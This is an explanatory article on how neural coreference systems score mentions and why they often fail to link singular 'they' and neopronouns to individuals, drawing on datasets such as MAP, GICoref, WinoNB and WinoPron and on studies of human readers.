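Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, introduced a design that many later systems build on. It has four steps:

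1. The system treats every stretch of up to ten words as a possible mention. A text of T words contains T(T + 1)/2 stretches of any length. The 12 words of "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored the most goals" contain 78, and 75 of those have ten words or fewer. Most of them, such as "plays for the", don't refer to anything.
2. A neural network gives each stretch a mention score, s_m, based on its words and their context. The system keeps the highest-scoring stretches, at most 0.4 per word of text, and discards the rest. In this example it keeps four.
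3. The system compares each remaining stretch with up to 250 earlier ones. Each pair gets an antecedent score, s_a, which reflects how well the two fit together and how far apart they are.
4. For a stretch i and an earlier stretch j, the system adds up the three scores:

s(i, j) = s_m(i) + s_m(j) + s_a(i, j)

The system picks the earlier stretch of text with the highest total score, or "no antecedent" if all the totals are negative, because "no antecedent" always scores 0. If "they" links to "the nurse" and "the nurse" links to "River Hale", all three end up in the same group.

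The system learns these scores from documents in which people have marked the correct groups. It learns to give a high mention score only from stretches of text that belong to a marked group, so it has no such examples for a pronoun that never occurs in those documents.

*Word-Level Coreference Resolution* (2021) describes a 2018 successor that keeps the formula but adds a term for a quick first comparison of each pair. It still scores "no antecedent" as 0.

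### Why "they" went to the team

The sentence about Alice Smith comes from the survey by Dev and colleagues. A respondent tried it in the online demo of AllenNLP's coreference system, which linked "they" to the team. The original sentence continues "of any player last season", so the scorer is clearly one person. The survey does not give the system's scores, so the table uses invented numbers to show how such a result can come about. The last two rows replace "They" with "Xe".

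| Pronoun | Possible antecedent | Mention score of pronoun | Mention score of antecedent | Antecedent score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | Alice Smith | 2.5 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| They | the soccer team | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Xe | Alice Smith | −4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Xe | the soccer team | −4.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −4.5 |

For "They", the team has the highest total, 3.0, against 1.5 for Alice Smith and 0 for no antecedent. To turn totals into probabilities, the system raises e to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results. The team gets e^3.0 ÷ (e^3.0 + e^1.5 + e^0), or about 79%, and Alice Smith gets about 18%. The system recognised both "They" and "Alice Smith" as mentions but scored the link between them too low, as one would expect if its training documents often used "they" for teams and rarely for a named person. An antecedent score above −1.5 for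 Alice Smith would have corrected the link.

"Xe" fails for a different reason. "Alice Smith" is by far the better match, but the pronoun's own mention score of −4.0 brings both totals below zero, so the system chooses no antecedent. In practice, with that score, "Xe" would probably not be among the four stretches that remain after the second step, and the system would never compare it with "Alice Smith".

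As Lee and colleagues point out, the separate scores show whether a missing link comes from a low mention score or a low antecedent score. This can't be determined from the finished groups alone, because the system assigns "no antecedent" both to a word that isn't a mention and to the first mention of someone new.

When a system misses a pronoun, it loses the information attached to that pronoun. Survey respondents imagined a ranking that undercounts citations of a researcher who uses "xe", and a search of legal texts that undercounts cases of discrimination against non-binary people. When a system links a pronoun to the wrong word, it assigns the information to someone or something else, as happened when Alice's goals went to the team. Respondents also worried about misgendering, for example by a program that fills in a lease with "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they".

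Coreference systems can also wrongly link "they" to a plural noun in text that isn't about non-binary people. Lee and colleagues gave an example in 2017 from a passage about smoke signals that help a rescuer find a man overboard. The passage calls the man "them", but their system linked the word to "some ships". Lee and colleagues attributed the error to plural cues and a lack of common sense.

Coreference resolution in general depends heavily on finding the right mentions. When Lee and colleagues gave their system exactly the mentions that belonged to a group, its F1 score on news and other standard texts rose from 67.7 to 85.2.

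### What happens when the gender cues disappear?

Cao and Daumé wanted to know how much people and systems rely on gender to work out who a pronoun refers to. They built a dataset called MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun) from Wikipedia passages that each contain two names and a marked pronoun. The task is to say which name the pronoun refers to. They modelled MAP on GAP, a 2018 dataset in which both names always have the same gender, so gender can't be used to choose between them. MAP doesn't have this restriction because they wanted to see what happens when useful gender information is removed.

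They removed four kinds of cue:

| Cue | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Replace with "they", "xey" or "ze" | she → they |
| Names | Replace with a random initial and last name | Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt → M. Booth |
| Gendered nouns | Replace with a neutral noun | sister → sibling |
| Titles | Delete | Mrs. → nothing |

The examples come from a passage about a sister of US president Lyndon B. Johnson who worked at the Library of Congress. After all four changes, the passage describes M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider, the 36th president, and says that "they" worked at the library. Readers must work out who "they" is from the passage's grammar and sense. If "she" is restored, it is the only word that marks anyone's gender, but readers choose Booth because they know that every US president so far has been a man. Any difference in accuracy between these two versions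 must come from social gender, people's expectations about who does what.

Cao and Daumé ran the experiment both by restoring cues to the fully stripped text and by removing one kind of cue at a time from the original text. The annotators were crowdworkers from five English-speaking countries who were told in the instructions to expect singular "they" and neopronouns.

Neutral pronouns lowered the annotators' accuracy the most. Replacing the names also lowered it significantly, while changing gendered nouns or titles did not. But only 49% of the passages had a gendered noun and only 3% had a title, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of titles. Once the pronoun was neutral, restoring all the other cues made almost no difference. This makes sense, because knowing that Rebekah is usually a woman's name doesn't help a reader decide who "they" is. The annotators also felt less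 sure in the versions where they made more mistakes.

Coreference systems learn from annotators' answers. If annotators treat a person's name as evidence of that person's pronoun, the training data will contain the same assumption.

Cao and Daumé then ran five freely available systems on the same passages: AllenNLP's, Hugging Face's, and three from Stanford, based respectively on hand-written rules, statistical learning and a neural network. All five were significantly less accurate than people. Their results mostly followed the same pattern, and accuracy dropped sharply when neutral pronouns replaced gendered ones. The rule-based system also did much worse without names. Cao and Daumé conclude that the systems rely heavily on inferences from gender.

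That is probably only part of the explanation. Replacing "she" with "ze" removes a gender cue, but it also adds a word the system may not recognise as a pronoun. In Cao and Daumé's other test, two of the same five systems never recognised a neopronoun. Some of the drop on MAP must therefore come from missed pronouns, but the results don't show how much.

Using gender as evidence is sometimes reasonable. Cao and Daumé accept linking "his" to Tom in "Tom and Mary went to his house" if nothing else is known about the two. Systems go wrong when they let gender override better evidence. Cao and Daumé gave two of the systems the text "Tom and Mary are at home. Tom regards herself in the mirror." English grammar requires "herself" to refer to Tom, but both systems linked it to Mary.

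The edited passages also make the task harder than real writing would. A writer who called both Booth and Schneider "they" would probably repeat a last name where the pronoun was unclear. Cao and Daumé therefore regard the effect on annotators as an upper bound.

### Lists that give every name a gender

Some coreference systems take their assumptions about gender from existing data. Developers have often used a list from 2006 that records how often each name occurs with "he", "she", "it" and "they" in a large collection of text. "Bill Clinton", for example, occurs with "he" in 97.7% of cases. Developers usually label the four columns male, female, neuter and plural, so no column is correct for an individual who uses "they".

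Cao and Daumé took 104 non-binary people from a Wikipedia list and looked them up in the 2006 list. Of the 41 who use only "they", the 2006 list classed 39% as male, 32% as female, 12% as neuter and 5% as plural, and did not contain the other 12%. Even among the 36 who use just "he" or just "she", it matched only half.

Cao and Daumé also examined a sample of earlier papers that mention gender. Of the 14 coreference papers where neopronouns or the use of "they" for a specific person were relevant, only one covered either.

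### Real texts by and about trans and non-binary people

To test systems on unedited writing, Cao and Daumé assembled GICoref, the Gender Inclusive Coreference dataset. Its 95 documents are English Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the authors' permission. They cut nearly all the longer documents to 1,000 words. Of the pronouns, 27% are forms of "he", 20% of "she", 35% of "they" and 18% neopronouns. Some of the people change their name or pronouns partway through a document.

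Both researchers marked the groups in every document by hand. Their versions agreed closely, with an F1 score of 92% when they treated one as the answer key for the other. Most disagreements were oversights. They found only about three pronouns that could reasonably refer to more than one person, so the texts were clear enough for attentive readers.

Cao and Daumé scored the systems with LEA, the Link-based Entity-Aware metric, which Moosavi and Strube (2016) designed in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?* to count correct links between mentions. A person with n mentions has n(n − 1)/2 links, one for every pair. Suppose a text mentions a swimmer four times, as "Robin Vale", "ze", "zir" and "the swimmer", which makes six links. A system that groups only "Robin Vale" and "the swimmer" gets one of the six links right, and a system that groups three of the four mentions gets three.

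LEA then weights each person or thing by its number of mentions:

recall = Σ (mentions × share of links found) ÷ Σ mentions

Suppose the same text mentions a coach three times, and the system links all three. Recall is (4 × 1/6 + 3 × 1) ÷ (4 + 3), or about 52%. Precision uses the same formula with the system's groups in place of the correct ones, and here it is 100% because every link the system made is right. The F1 score is 69%. A system that leaves out pronouns it doesn't recognise can have high precision and low recall.

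Older metrics can give credit for worthless answers. In the Alice Smith example, the correct group is "Alice Smith" and "They", but the system grouped "the soccer team" with "They". LEA scores this answer zero because its only link is wrong. B³, an older metric, scores it 25% because "They" appears in a group. MUC, another older metric, favours groups that are too large. Moosavi and Strube calculated that putting every correct mention in a standard test into one giant group would earn a MUC score of 87.9, when one of the best systems of the time scored 72.6.

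### What the five systems missed

The table gives each system's LEA scores on GICoref and the share of pronouns it recognised as mentions, whether or not it linked them correctly. All figures are percentages.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | "He" and "she" recognised | "They" recognised | Neopronouns recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP | 40.4 | 29.2 | 33.9 | 96.4 | 93.0 | 25.4 |
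| Hugging Face | 68.8 | 22.3 | 33.6 | 95.4 | 85.0 | 21.1 |
| Stanford, rules | 50.8 | 23.9 | 32.5 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 0.0 |
| Stanford, statistical | 59.8 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 20.4 |
| Stanford, neural | 59.4 | 24.0 | 34.2 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 0.0 |

The best F1 score on GICoref was about 34%, from Stanford's neural system, which reaches 60% on the standard test, CoNLL-2012. Gender is unlikely to account for the whole 26-point drop, because coreference systems generally do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024) trained four newer systems on the standard data and tested them on a collection of other genres that wasn't focused on gender. Scores fell by about 14 or 15 points. Their systems and metric were different, so this drop can't simply be subtracted from the 26 points, but it suggests that GICoref's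 fan fiction and magazine articles would have been difficult anyway.

The recognition rates are better evidence of a problem with particular pronouns, since the pronouns being compared come from the same dataset. Every system recognised at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". The average was about 90% for "they" and 13% for neopronouns. Neopronouns make up 18 of every 100 pronouns in GICoref. An average system would miss about 21 of those 100 pronouns, and about 16 of the missed pronouns would be neopronouns.

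The 90% for "they" is weak evidence that a system can interpret the word as referring to one person. The figure covers every use of "they", including the plural, and a system gets credit for recognising the word even if it then links it to a football team. Schema sentences, which are written so that a small edit changes the correct antecedent, are a better test of this ability.

Missed pronouns can't explain most of the low recall. Suppose a person has ten mentions, and a system misses two pronouns but groups the other eight mentions correctly. It still finds 28 of the 45 links, or 62%. The five systems had an LEA recall of 22% to 29%, so they must also have missed other mentions, such as names, or failed to connect many of the mentions they recognised.

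In Cao and Daumé's examples, systems either miss a pronoun or fail to link it to the right person. One sentence uses "ze" for a person called Vasold, who spoke to the school newspaper after a win. Hugging Face's system recognised "ze" but didn't link it to Vasold, while Stanford's rule-based system didn't recognise "ze" at all. Another sentence describes an artwork in which Sulkowicz carried a mattress around campus, and states that Sulkowicz uses "they". Hugging Face's system linked "they" to the artwork. Stanford's rule-based system recognised the "they" that refers to Sulkowicz but didn't link it to anything.

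Familiar pronouns can also cause errors. In "As the son of a military father, she faced many challenges", both systems treated the son and "she" as two different people. "She" conflicts with the lexical gender of "son".

### When the text itself misgenders someone

GICoref also contains passages in which a character or writer uses the wrong name or pronoun for someone. In one story, a student called Frisk uses "they", but a teacher calls them "Felix" and uses "his". When a classmate objects, the teacher insists on the name on the class list.

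It isn't obvious whether a coreference system should link "Felix" and "his" to Frisk. Both words refer to Frisk, so leaving them out is an error. But if the text is about a real person, an answer key that includes them presents a deadname and a wrong pronoun as ordinary ways to refer to that person, which may itself be harmful. A system could avoid both problems by linking such words to the person and marking them as incorrect. None of the five systems could do this, and doing it would not have raised their scores on any standard metric.

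Cao and Daumé therefore scored every system twice, once with the incorrect references in the person's group and once with them in a separate group. Every score changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, because only 0.6% of the references to people were incorrect. An average over all mentions is a poor measure of something so rare and potentially hurtful.

The usual metrics also penalize a missed "xyr" no more than a missed "he". Moosavi and Strube's LEA metric could partly correct this because it lets users weight each entity by something other than its number of mentions. For instance, a developer could give more weight to people who use neopronouns. The score still wouldn't show which references in a text are wrong.

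### How far the results reach

Both datasets are in English, so they don't show how systems handle languages where adjectives or verbs also mark gender. GICoref is small and mostly Western, although Cao and Daumé deliberately included people with gender identities from elsewhere, such as India's hijra and Samoa's fa'afafine. Cao and Daumé had limited material to choose from because many publications did not yet allow gender-inclusive language or had only just begun to.

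The systems are also old. The newest of the three Stanford systems dates from 2016, and the original system of Lee and colleagues scored 67.2 on the standard test. Porada and colleagues list later systems, most of them descended from that design, that score 77 to 83. Those gains don't show that the systems have improved for non-binary people, because the standard test comes from OntoNotes, which does not contain the newer uses of "they" (Hartmann, 2026, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*).

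Hartmann asked people and language models whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or specific to one person. The pronoun was already marked, so the task tested whether a model understands "they", but not whether a system would recognise it as a mention.

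## Can coreference systems read "they" as one person?

Older systems usually recognised "they" as a mention on GICoref. A system that does this may still fail to link "they" to one person when the text also mentions a group it could refer to. Schema sentences can test for this failure, although the first ones about gender had a different purpose.

### Schema sentences and stereotypes

Schema sentences take their format from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense for machines. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) adapted the format to test for stereotypes about occupations. One pair of sentences begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". "She" is the paramedic if the sentence ends with "knew it was too late", and the passenger if it ends with "was already dead". Changing "she" to "he" or "they" should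 not change either answer.

Their dataset, Winogender, has two templates for each of 60 occupations. Each template comes with three pronouns and with two versions of the other person, one specific ("the passenger") and one generic ("someone"), which makes 720 sentences. The person with the occupation is the right answer in exactly half of them, so a perfect system would score 50% in every cell of this table:

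| System | Links "he" to the occupation | Links "she" to the occupation | Links "they" to the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

When only the pronoun changed from "he" to "she", the rule-based system changed its answer in 68% of cases, the statistical system in 28% and the neural system in 13%. The changes followed real employment patterns and exaggerated them. Women held 38.5% of management jobs in the United States, for example, but none of the three systems linked "she" to "the manager".

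Another paper called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), introduced a similar dataset, WinoBias, at about the same time. It has 3,160 sentences, each of which mentions people in two different occupations. The sentences are split evenly between two types. In the first, readers need knowledge of the world to find the antecedent, and in the second, grammar is enough. An invented example of the second type is "The nurse called the lawyer and then thanked her for the advice", where "her" has to be the lawyer because a pronoun for the nurse would be "herself". Across three systems, the average F1 score was 21.1 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. For the neural system of Lee and colleagues, the gap was 26.6 points on the first type and 13.5 on the second.

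These sentences are deliberately hard. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, the same neural system's F1 score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Stereotypes therefore seem to matter most when the text gives a system few other clues. Rudinger and colleagues also warn that schemas can prove that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased.

Neither dataset tests whether a system can choose between a singular and a plural "they". WinoBias contains only "he" and "she". Winogender includes "they", but both candidates are individuals, so a system that treats it as plural has no group to pick. Such a system may leave the pronoun unlinked, as the three systems often did, or it may pick one of the two people and be right by luck. The people in Winogender also have no names, so the sentences can't test personal singular "they".

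### Riley or the paramedics

Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, built a test of exactly this choice. They turned one of the two people into a group and gave the other a name:

- "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they knew it was too late."
- "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they were already dead."

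"They" means the paramedics in the first sentence and Riley in the second. Baumler and Rudinger call such sentences WinoNB schemas. They adapted the schemas by hand from Winogender, WinoBias, the original Winograd schemas and a fourth, similar collection. The edits often went beyond adding a plural ending. "Performed CPR" became "tried to help", because a group doesn't perform CPR on one person. "The physicians warned Riley" sounded as if all the doctors were speaking at once, so "the physicians" became "several physicians". The researchers dropped sentences about animals or objects, as well as situations that made sense only for one person or only for a group.

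This left 4,077 templates, split almost evenly between singular and plural answers. Fifteen names fill the slot for the individual: five given mostly to girls, such as Emma, five given mostly to boys, such as Noah, and five given to both, such as Riley and Casey. Putting every name in every template produces 61,155 test sentences. Another version replaces the name with "someone", to test generic singular "they".

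The table gives the share of sentences that each of five systems resolved correctly. The last column adds the scores for personal and plural "they".

| System | Personal singular | Generic singular | Plural | Personal + plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' 2018 system | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% | 99.2 |
| Clark and Manning | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% | 96.6 |
| Hugging Face | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% | 100.1 |
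| BERT | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 99.1 |
| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% | 99.1 |

Hugging Face's system linked "they" to the named person in only 1.3% of the GICoref sentences that called for it. The system usually recognised "they" as a mention, so a failure to detect the pronoun can't explain the low rate.

The average score for generic "they" was about 31%, but three systems got between 42% and 62% of these sentences right, and two got 1% or 2%. Lee and colleagues' 2018 system went from 0.8% to 41.6% when "someone" replaced the name. It can evidently link "they" to a single person, but usually fails when that person has a name like Riley. This is consistent with training on older texts, which rarely used "they" for a named person.

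### Does the end of the sentence matter?

Together, the singular and plural scores suggest that the systems hardly use the end of the sentence, even though their plural scores are almost perfect. A system that ignored the ending, picking the named person in a fixed share p of the sentences and the group in the rest, would score p on the singular sentences and 1 − p on the plural ones, for a total of 100%. If it always picked the group, it would score 0% and 100%. A reader who gets 96% of both kinds right has a total of 192%.

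The five totals lie between 96.6 and 100.1. The systems behave almost exactly as if "they were already dead" and "they knew it was too late" were the same words. When they score possible antecedents, the match between "they" and a plural noun counts for so much that the rest of the sentence can rarely outweigh it. A system that scores 98% on plural "they" therefore does so mostly because it picks the plural noun by default.

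The calculation is slightly too simple, because a system can also pick neither candidate, as BERT did in about 5% of the personal singular sentences. If BERT did so equally often in the plural ones and ignored the ending, its two scores would add up to about 95. Their actual total of 99.1 may therefore reflect a little sensitivity to meaning. The results by source support this. On the sentences adapted from Winogender, BERT got 19.9% of the singular and 94.9% of the plural ones right, a total of nearly 115. On those adapted from WinoBias, which evidently make up most of the test, the total was about 98.

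### Why BERT did better than SpanBERT

All five systems learned coreference from OntoNotes. Baumler and Rudinger sampled 100 of its sentences that contain "they" or "them" and found no case of personal singular "they". In a few, the pronoun referred to an institution, such as Kraft Foods. In many others, the sentence alone didn't show how many people or things "they" stood for. Rare examples could still exist in OntoNotes, since even if 3% of all such sentences had the personal use, a sample of 100 would miss it about one time in twenty.

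The language models BERT and SpanBERT were trained on a large collection of books and English Wikipedia before they were trained on OntoNotes. Wikipedia has officially allowed singular "they" since at least 2017, and Baumler and Rudinger speculate that BERT learned the personal use there and retained some of it. SpanBERT had similar early training but got less than half BERT's score. Because SpanBERT does better on OntoNotes itself, they suspect that it fits that dataset more closely and so retained less of whatever it had learned about singular "they".

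They did not test this by changing the training data, and part of BERT's advantage may simply come from a weaker preference for reading "they" as a group. BERT seems to pick the named person more often both when that is right and when it is wrong, since its plural score is the lowest of the five and its total score is the same as SpanBERT's.

The choice of name had a smaller effect. On sentences from Winogender, BERT was about 7.5% more likely to make a mistake with names such as Noah and William than with the other ten names. Where the other systems showed a significant difference, it was generally in the same direction. Baumler and Rudinger suggest that the systems associate common boys' names with "he" more strongly than they associate common girls' names with "she".

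### What WinoPron changed

The systems in the WinoNB test date from 2016 to 2020. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WINOPRON*, tested newer ones after finding several flaws in Winogender:

- Some pairs were not parallel. In one, a counsellor tells a patient about a duty to report certain issues, and in its partner the patient tells the counsellor about past substance abuse. The pronoun refers to the first person mentioned both times, so a system that always picks the first person gets both right.
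- Of the 120 templates, 89 used a subject form such as "he", 27 a possessive such as "his", and only 4 an object form such as "him".
- In 17% of the templates, the verb had to change for "they", as in "he was" and "they were". A comparison of pronouns then also compares different verbs.

WinoPron, a replacement for Winogender, has 120 templates for each of the three pronoun forms. All 360 work unchanged with "he", "she", "they" and the neopronoun "xe", which gives 1,440 sentences. Every system scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points.

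WinoPron also has a simpler version of each sentence that mentions only one person, so confusion between two people can't explain a failure there. The table gives the percentage of sentences resolved correctly in each version. Results for "she" were always within five points of those for "he".

| System | Two people: "he" | Two people: "they" | Two people: "xe" | One person: "he" | One person: "they" | One person: "xe" |
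|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 78.6 | 58.9 | 4.4 | 86.4 | 60.3 | 1.1 |
| CAW-coref | 79.2 | 52.8 | 24.7 | 89.2 | 53.6 | 15.8 |
| SpanBERT, base | 62.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| SpanBERT, large | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.3 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 68.0 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 89.7 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 72.5 |

LingMess and CAW-coref, both from 2023, were among the best specialised coreference systems of their time. In sentences that mention just one person, both systems failed on "they" 40% to 46% of the time, always by leaving the pronoun unlinked. In sentences with two people, when LingMess linked "they" to anyone, it was right 79% of the time, almost the same as for "he" (80%). So LingMess often fails to link "they" to one person, but when it does, it uses the rest of the sentence as well as it does for "he".

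The base version of SpanBERT scored very differently on "they" depending on the test. It linked the pronoun to the only person available in 95.6% of WinoPron's one-person sentences, but scored only 6.7% on WinoNB, where a group competes with a named person. WinoPron has no competing group and refers to people as "the cashier" or "the customer" instead of by name, and both differences could have made the task easier. SpanBERT's two-person results differed little between pronouns, but in the base version this was partly because it did poorly on both "he" and "they". It got both sentences of a pair right only 24.3% of the time, when guessing would achieve 25%.

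FLAN-T5 is a general language model from Google, trained on coreference among many other tasks. Its two largest versions did best, scoring nearly as high on "they" as on "he". But most of the prompts listed the two people as the possible answers, so in those cases the model didn't have to reject a plural reading. Gautam and colleagues add that a strong language model may solve some of the sentences through word associations alone, so the scores may overstate its ability to resolve coreference.

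Object forms were the hardest for every system. FLAN-T5-xxl resolved 96.3% of subject forms correctly, 90.0% of possessives and 78.6% of object forms, averaged over the four pronouns. Frequency may be part of the reason, since "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in language models' training text. The test sentences may also contribute. In one, a counsellor and a patient agree on biweekly sessions "for them to be able to afford it", where "them" should mean the patient but could easily mean both.

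### Separating bias from poor performance

A system that gets a sentence wrong with "they" may be biased, or it may be unable to solve the sentence with any pronoun. To distinguish these cases, Gautam and colleagues first keep only the sentence pairs in which the system picks one of the two people each time. From these, they select the pairs in which it gets both sentences right with at least one pronoun. They then check whether it picks the same person in both sentences when given other pronouns.

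For example, a cashier may tell a customer that "their card was declined" or that "their shift ended soon". Suppose a system resolves both sentences correctly when the pronoun is "his" but picks the customer both times when it is "their". That system has a negative bias between "their" and "cashier". If it instead picks the cashier both times for "their", the bias is positive.

Gautam and colleagues applied this measure to the two SpanBERT models. The smaller (base) model was more biased, and both had more negative biases than positive ones. The results varied even between forms of one pronoun. The base model was biased towards linking "them" to a manager but against linking "their" to one. There was only one pair of sentences for each occupation and form, so a contradiction like this may come from the wording of a sentence. The measure also begins by discarding sentences in which a system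 leaves the pronoun unlinked, so it would miss the main fault of LingMess and CAW-coref.

WinoPron extended the tests to systems from 2023, but it does not repeat the choice between Riley and the paramedics. In *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (2026), Gautam tests larger language models on a different task, in which the model must produce the right pronoun for someone.

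### Isn't "they" ambiguous for people too?

One could object that these tests penalize systems for an ambiguity in English. Gautam and colleagues found that singular "they" was the biggest source of ambiguity when they wrote their test templates. If an advisor and a student meet to discuss "their" future, the future may be the student's or a shared one. The researchers discarded such sentences.

Checks with human readers suggest that few ambiguous sentences remained. Rudinger and colleagues collected ten answers for each Winogender sentence, and 94.9% matched the intended ones. A majority chose the right person in all but two sentences. Both exceptions used "they", but a majority chose correctly in the other 238 sentences with "they". For WinoPron, an independent annotator judged that 98.2% of the sentences had one clear and correct answer.

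The evidence for WinoNB is more limited, because only one fluent speaker checked it, answering 96 of 100 randomly chosen templates correctly. About half of the templates have a singular answer, so even if all four mistakes were on singular "they", the speaker's accuracy on those sentences would be about 92%, compared with BERT's 14.5%. A larger group that included people unfamiliar with personal "they" might do worse, but it would have to do very badly to score as low as BERT.

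Like the systems, people tend to read "they" as plural when a sentence allows either reading. Arnold, Mayo and Dong, in *My pronouns are they/them*, introduced participants to Alex, who uses "they", and to Liz and Will. Participants then read short stories and said who had done something. After "Alex went running. They fell down", participants chose Alex alone 98% to 99% of the time. When Alex went running with Liz, "they" could mean either Alex or both, and participants chose Alex alone half the time or less.

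The size of the drop in singular answers depended on what participants knew and on the order of the names. When the instructions stated everyone's pronouns, 37% to 50% of answers were singular if the story mentioned Alex first, and about 30% if it mentioned Alex second. When participants had only seen examples of Alex's pronoun, 11% to 22% of answers were singular with Alex first, and 1% to 10% with Alex second. These figures exclude 33 people who gave at least one plural answer in practice stories about Alex alone, so they overstate how readily English speakers in general accept the singular reading.

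Much like SpanBERT, people read "they" as one person when there is only one candidate, and usually as a group when there is a choice. But "They fell down" doesn't show whether Liz fell too. In the WinoNB sentences, the ending shows whether "they" means one person or a group, and the human checker followed it. People start with a similar default but drop it when the sentence requires another reading, which the systems hardly ever did.

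*Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations* (Morris, Snedeker and Prasad, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people read "they" without delay after a generic phrase like "every policeman", but slow down when it refers to a particular person whose gender they know or assume. The coreference systems that could handle singular "they" at all also did better with the generic use. But where readers mainly slow down, the systems give wrong answers.

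Singular "they" becomes easier to process with experience. Morris and colleagues recorded the brain activity of participants who knew many non-binary people; about half of the participants were non-binary. The participants listened to sentences such as "John decided to treat themselves to sushi", and versions with "himself" and "herself". After "every woman" or "some woman", "himself" produced the strong response that usually follows a grammatical error, but "themselves" did not. After a name, the response to "themselves" fell between the responses to the matching and mismatched pronouns, although this comparison was not planned in advance. The sentences mentioned no group that "themselves" could refer to, so the study measures how easily people accept singular "they", not how they choose between a singular and a plural reading.

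Even brief exposure can shift that choice. Ye and Arnold (2026), in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, told 81 students which pronouns Alex, Liz and Will use, then played them 24 stories. For some students "they" always meant Alex in these stories, and for the others it always meant two people. The students also heard ambiguous stories interspersed with these, such as one in which Liz hands Alex a menu and "they" order wine. Students who kept hearing the plural use chose Alex alone in 27% of the ambiguous stories, compared with 53% for students who kept hearing the singular use. The coreference systems in the WinoNB test can't adjust this way, because their scoring stays fixed after training, however many documents about Riley they process.

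## Why do neopronouns fail more often than "they"?

The coreference systems in the WinoNB test usually interpreted "they" as referring to a group, but still treated it as a pronoun. Systems often don't treat a neopronoun as a pronoun at all. On GICoref, systems recognised about 90% of the uses of "they" but only 13% of the neopronouns.

Neopronouns fail more often largely because they are rare. Other words with the same spelling outnumber them, and the software that splits text into units for a language model tends to break rare words into pieces.

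### Rare as pronouns, common as something else

Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which has about 4.5 billion words. "He" occurs more than 15 million times, "they" 4.9 million and "she" 4.8 million. "Ze" occurs 7,400 times, "xe" 4,500 and "ey" 2,900. "Xe" therefore appears about once per million words, and "they" is more than 1,000 times as common.

Most of those few thousand occurrences are not pronouns either. "Xe" is usually the organisation, and "ze" is usually a Polish word, as in the book title *Pogodzic sie ze swiatem*. "Xem" appears in a Vietnamese title and "Zir" in the name of a place in the Struma Valley. A model trained on this text gets very little evidence that these words refer to people and a good deal that they mean something else.

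Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) collected figures in *MISGENDERED* that help separate the two problems. They gave 19 language models a statement such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence about Aamari with a gap for the pronoun. The model's answer was whichever of 11 pronouns it rated most likely in the gap, so guessing would score 9.1%. They also searched several collections of training text for each pronoun. The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, where a hit is a document containing a form of the pronoun.

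| Pronoun | Hits in C4 (millions) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| she | 348.0 | 76.3% |
| he | 552.7 | 75.4% |
| they | 769.3 | 34.2% |
| thon | 2.1 | 18.1% |
| xe | 2.5 | 14.1% |
| ze | 1.8 | 9.5% |
| ey | 15.8 | 9.0% |
| e | 248.7 | 5.9% |
| co | 172.0 | 2.1% |
| ae | 5.4 | 2.0% |
| vi | 12.9 | 1.0% |

The three neopronouns with the rarest spellings have the three highest scores, and they are also the rarest in the other two collections that Hossain and colleagues searched. "Co" is about 70 times as common as "xe" in C4, but one of the top documents for "co" is a sign company's list of towns in Colorado (CO), and one of the top documents for "e" teaches the letter E. So a common spelling doesn't help if the word is hardly ever used as a pronoun, and it may well lower the score.

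The exact ranking of the pronouns is less certain. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) also found that most models did best on "he" and "she", then "they", then "xe", "ze" and "ey". But it put "thon" in the bottom group, along with "co", "e", "ae" and "vi".

Because neopronouns are rare in training data, models also don't learn all of their forms, and they can't infer from "xe" that the possessive is "xyr". When Hossain and colleagues gave models only two of a neopronoun's five forms, average accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 9.4% when they gave all five. For "he" and "she", the number of forms given made almost no difference.

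### What a word vector makes of "xe"

GloVe, an older method, shows the effect of scarcity directly. It bases each word's vector on the words that occur near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Dev and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia, counting the words within 15 places of each word, and looked up the closest vectors to each pronoun. The neighbours of "he" include "man" and "himself", and those of "she" include "woman" and "herself". Near "they" are words like "their" and "while". "Xe" is closest to strings such as "gtx" and "py", and "ze" to others such as "zo" and "lvovic".

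In GloVe, the words closest to "xe" are abbreviations and word fragments. The words closest to "they" make sense, but none of them suggests an individual person the way "man" or "woman" does. GloVe gives each spelling one vector, so the singular and plural uses of "they" share a vector that mostly reflects the more common use.

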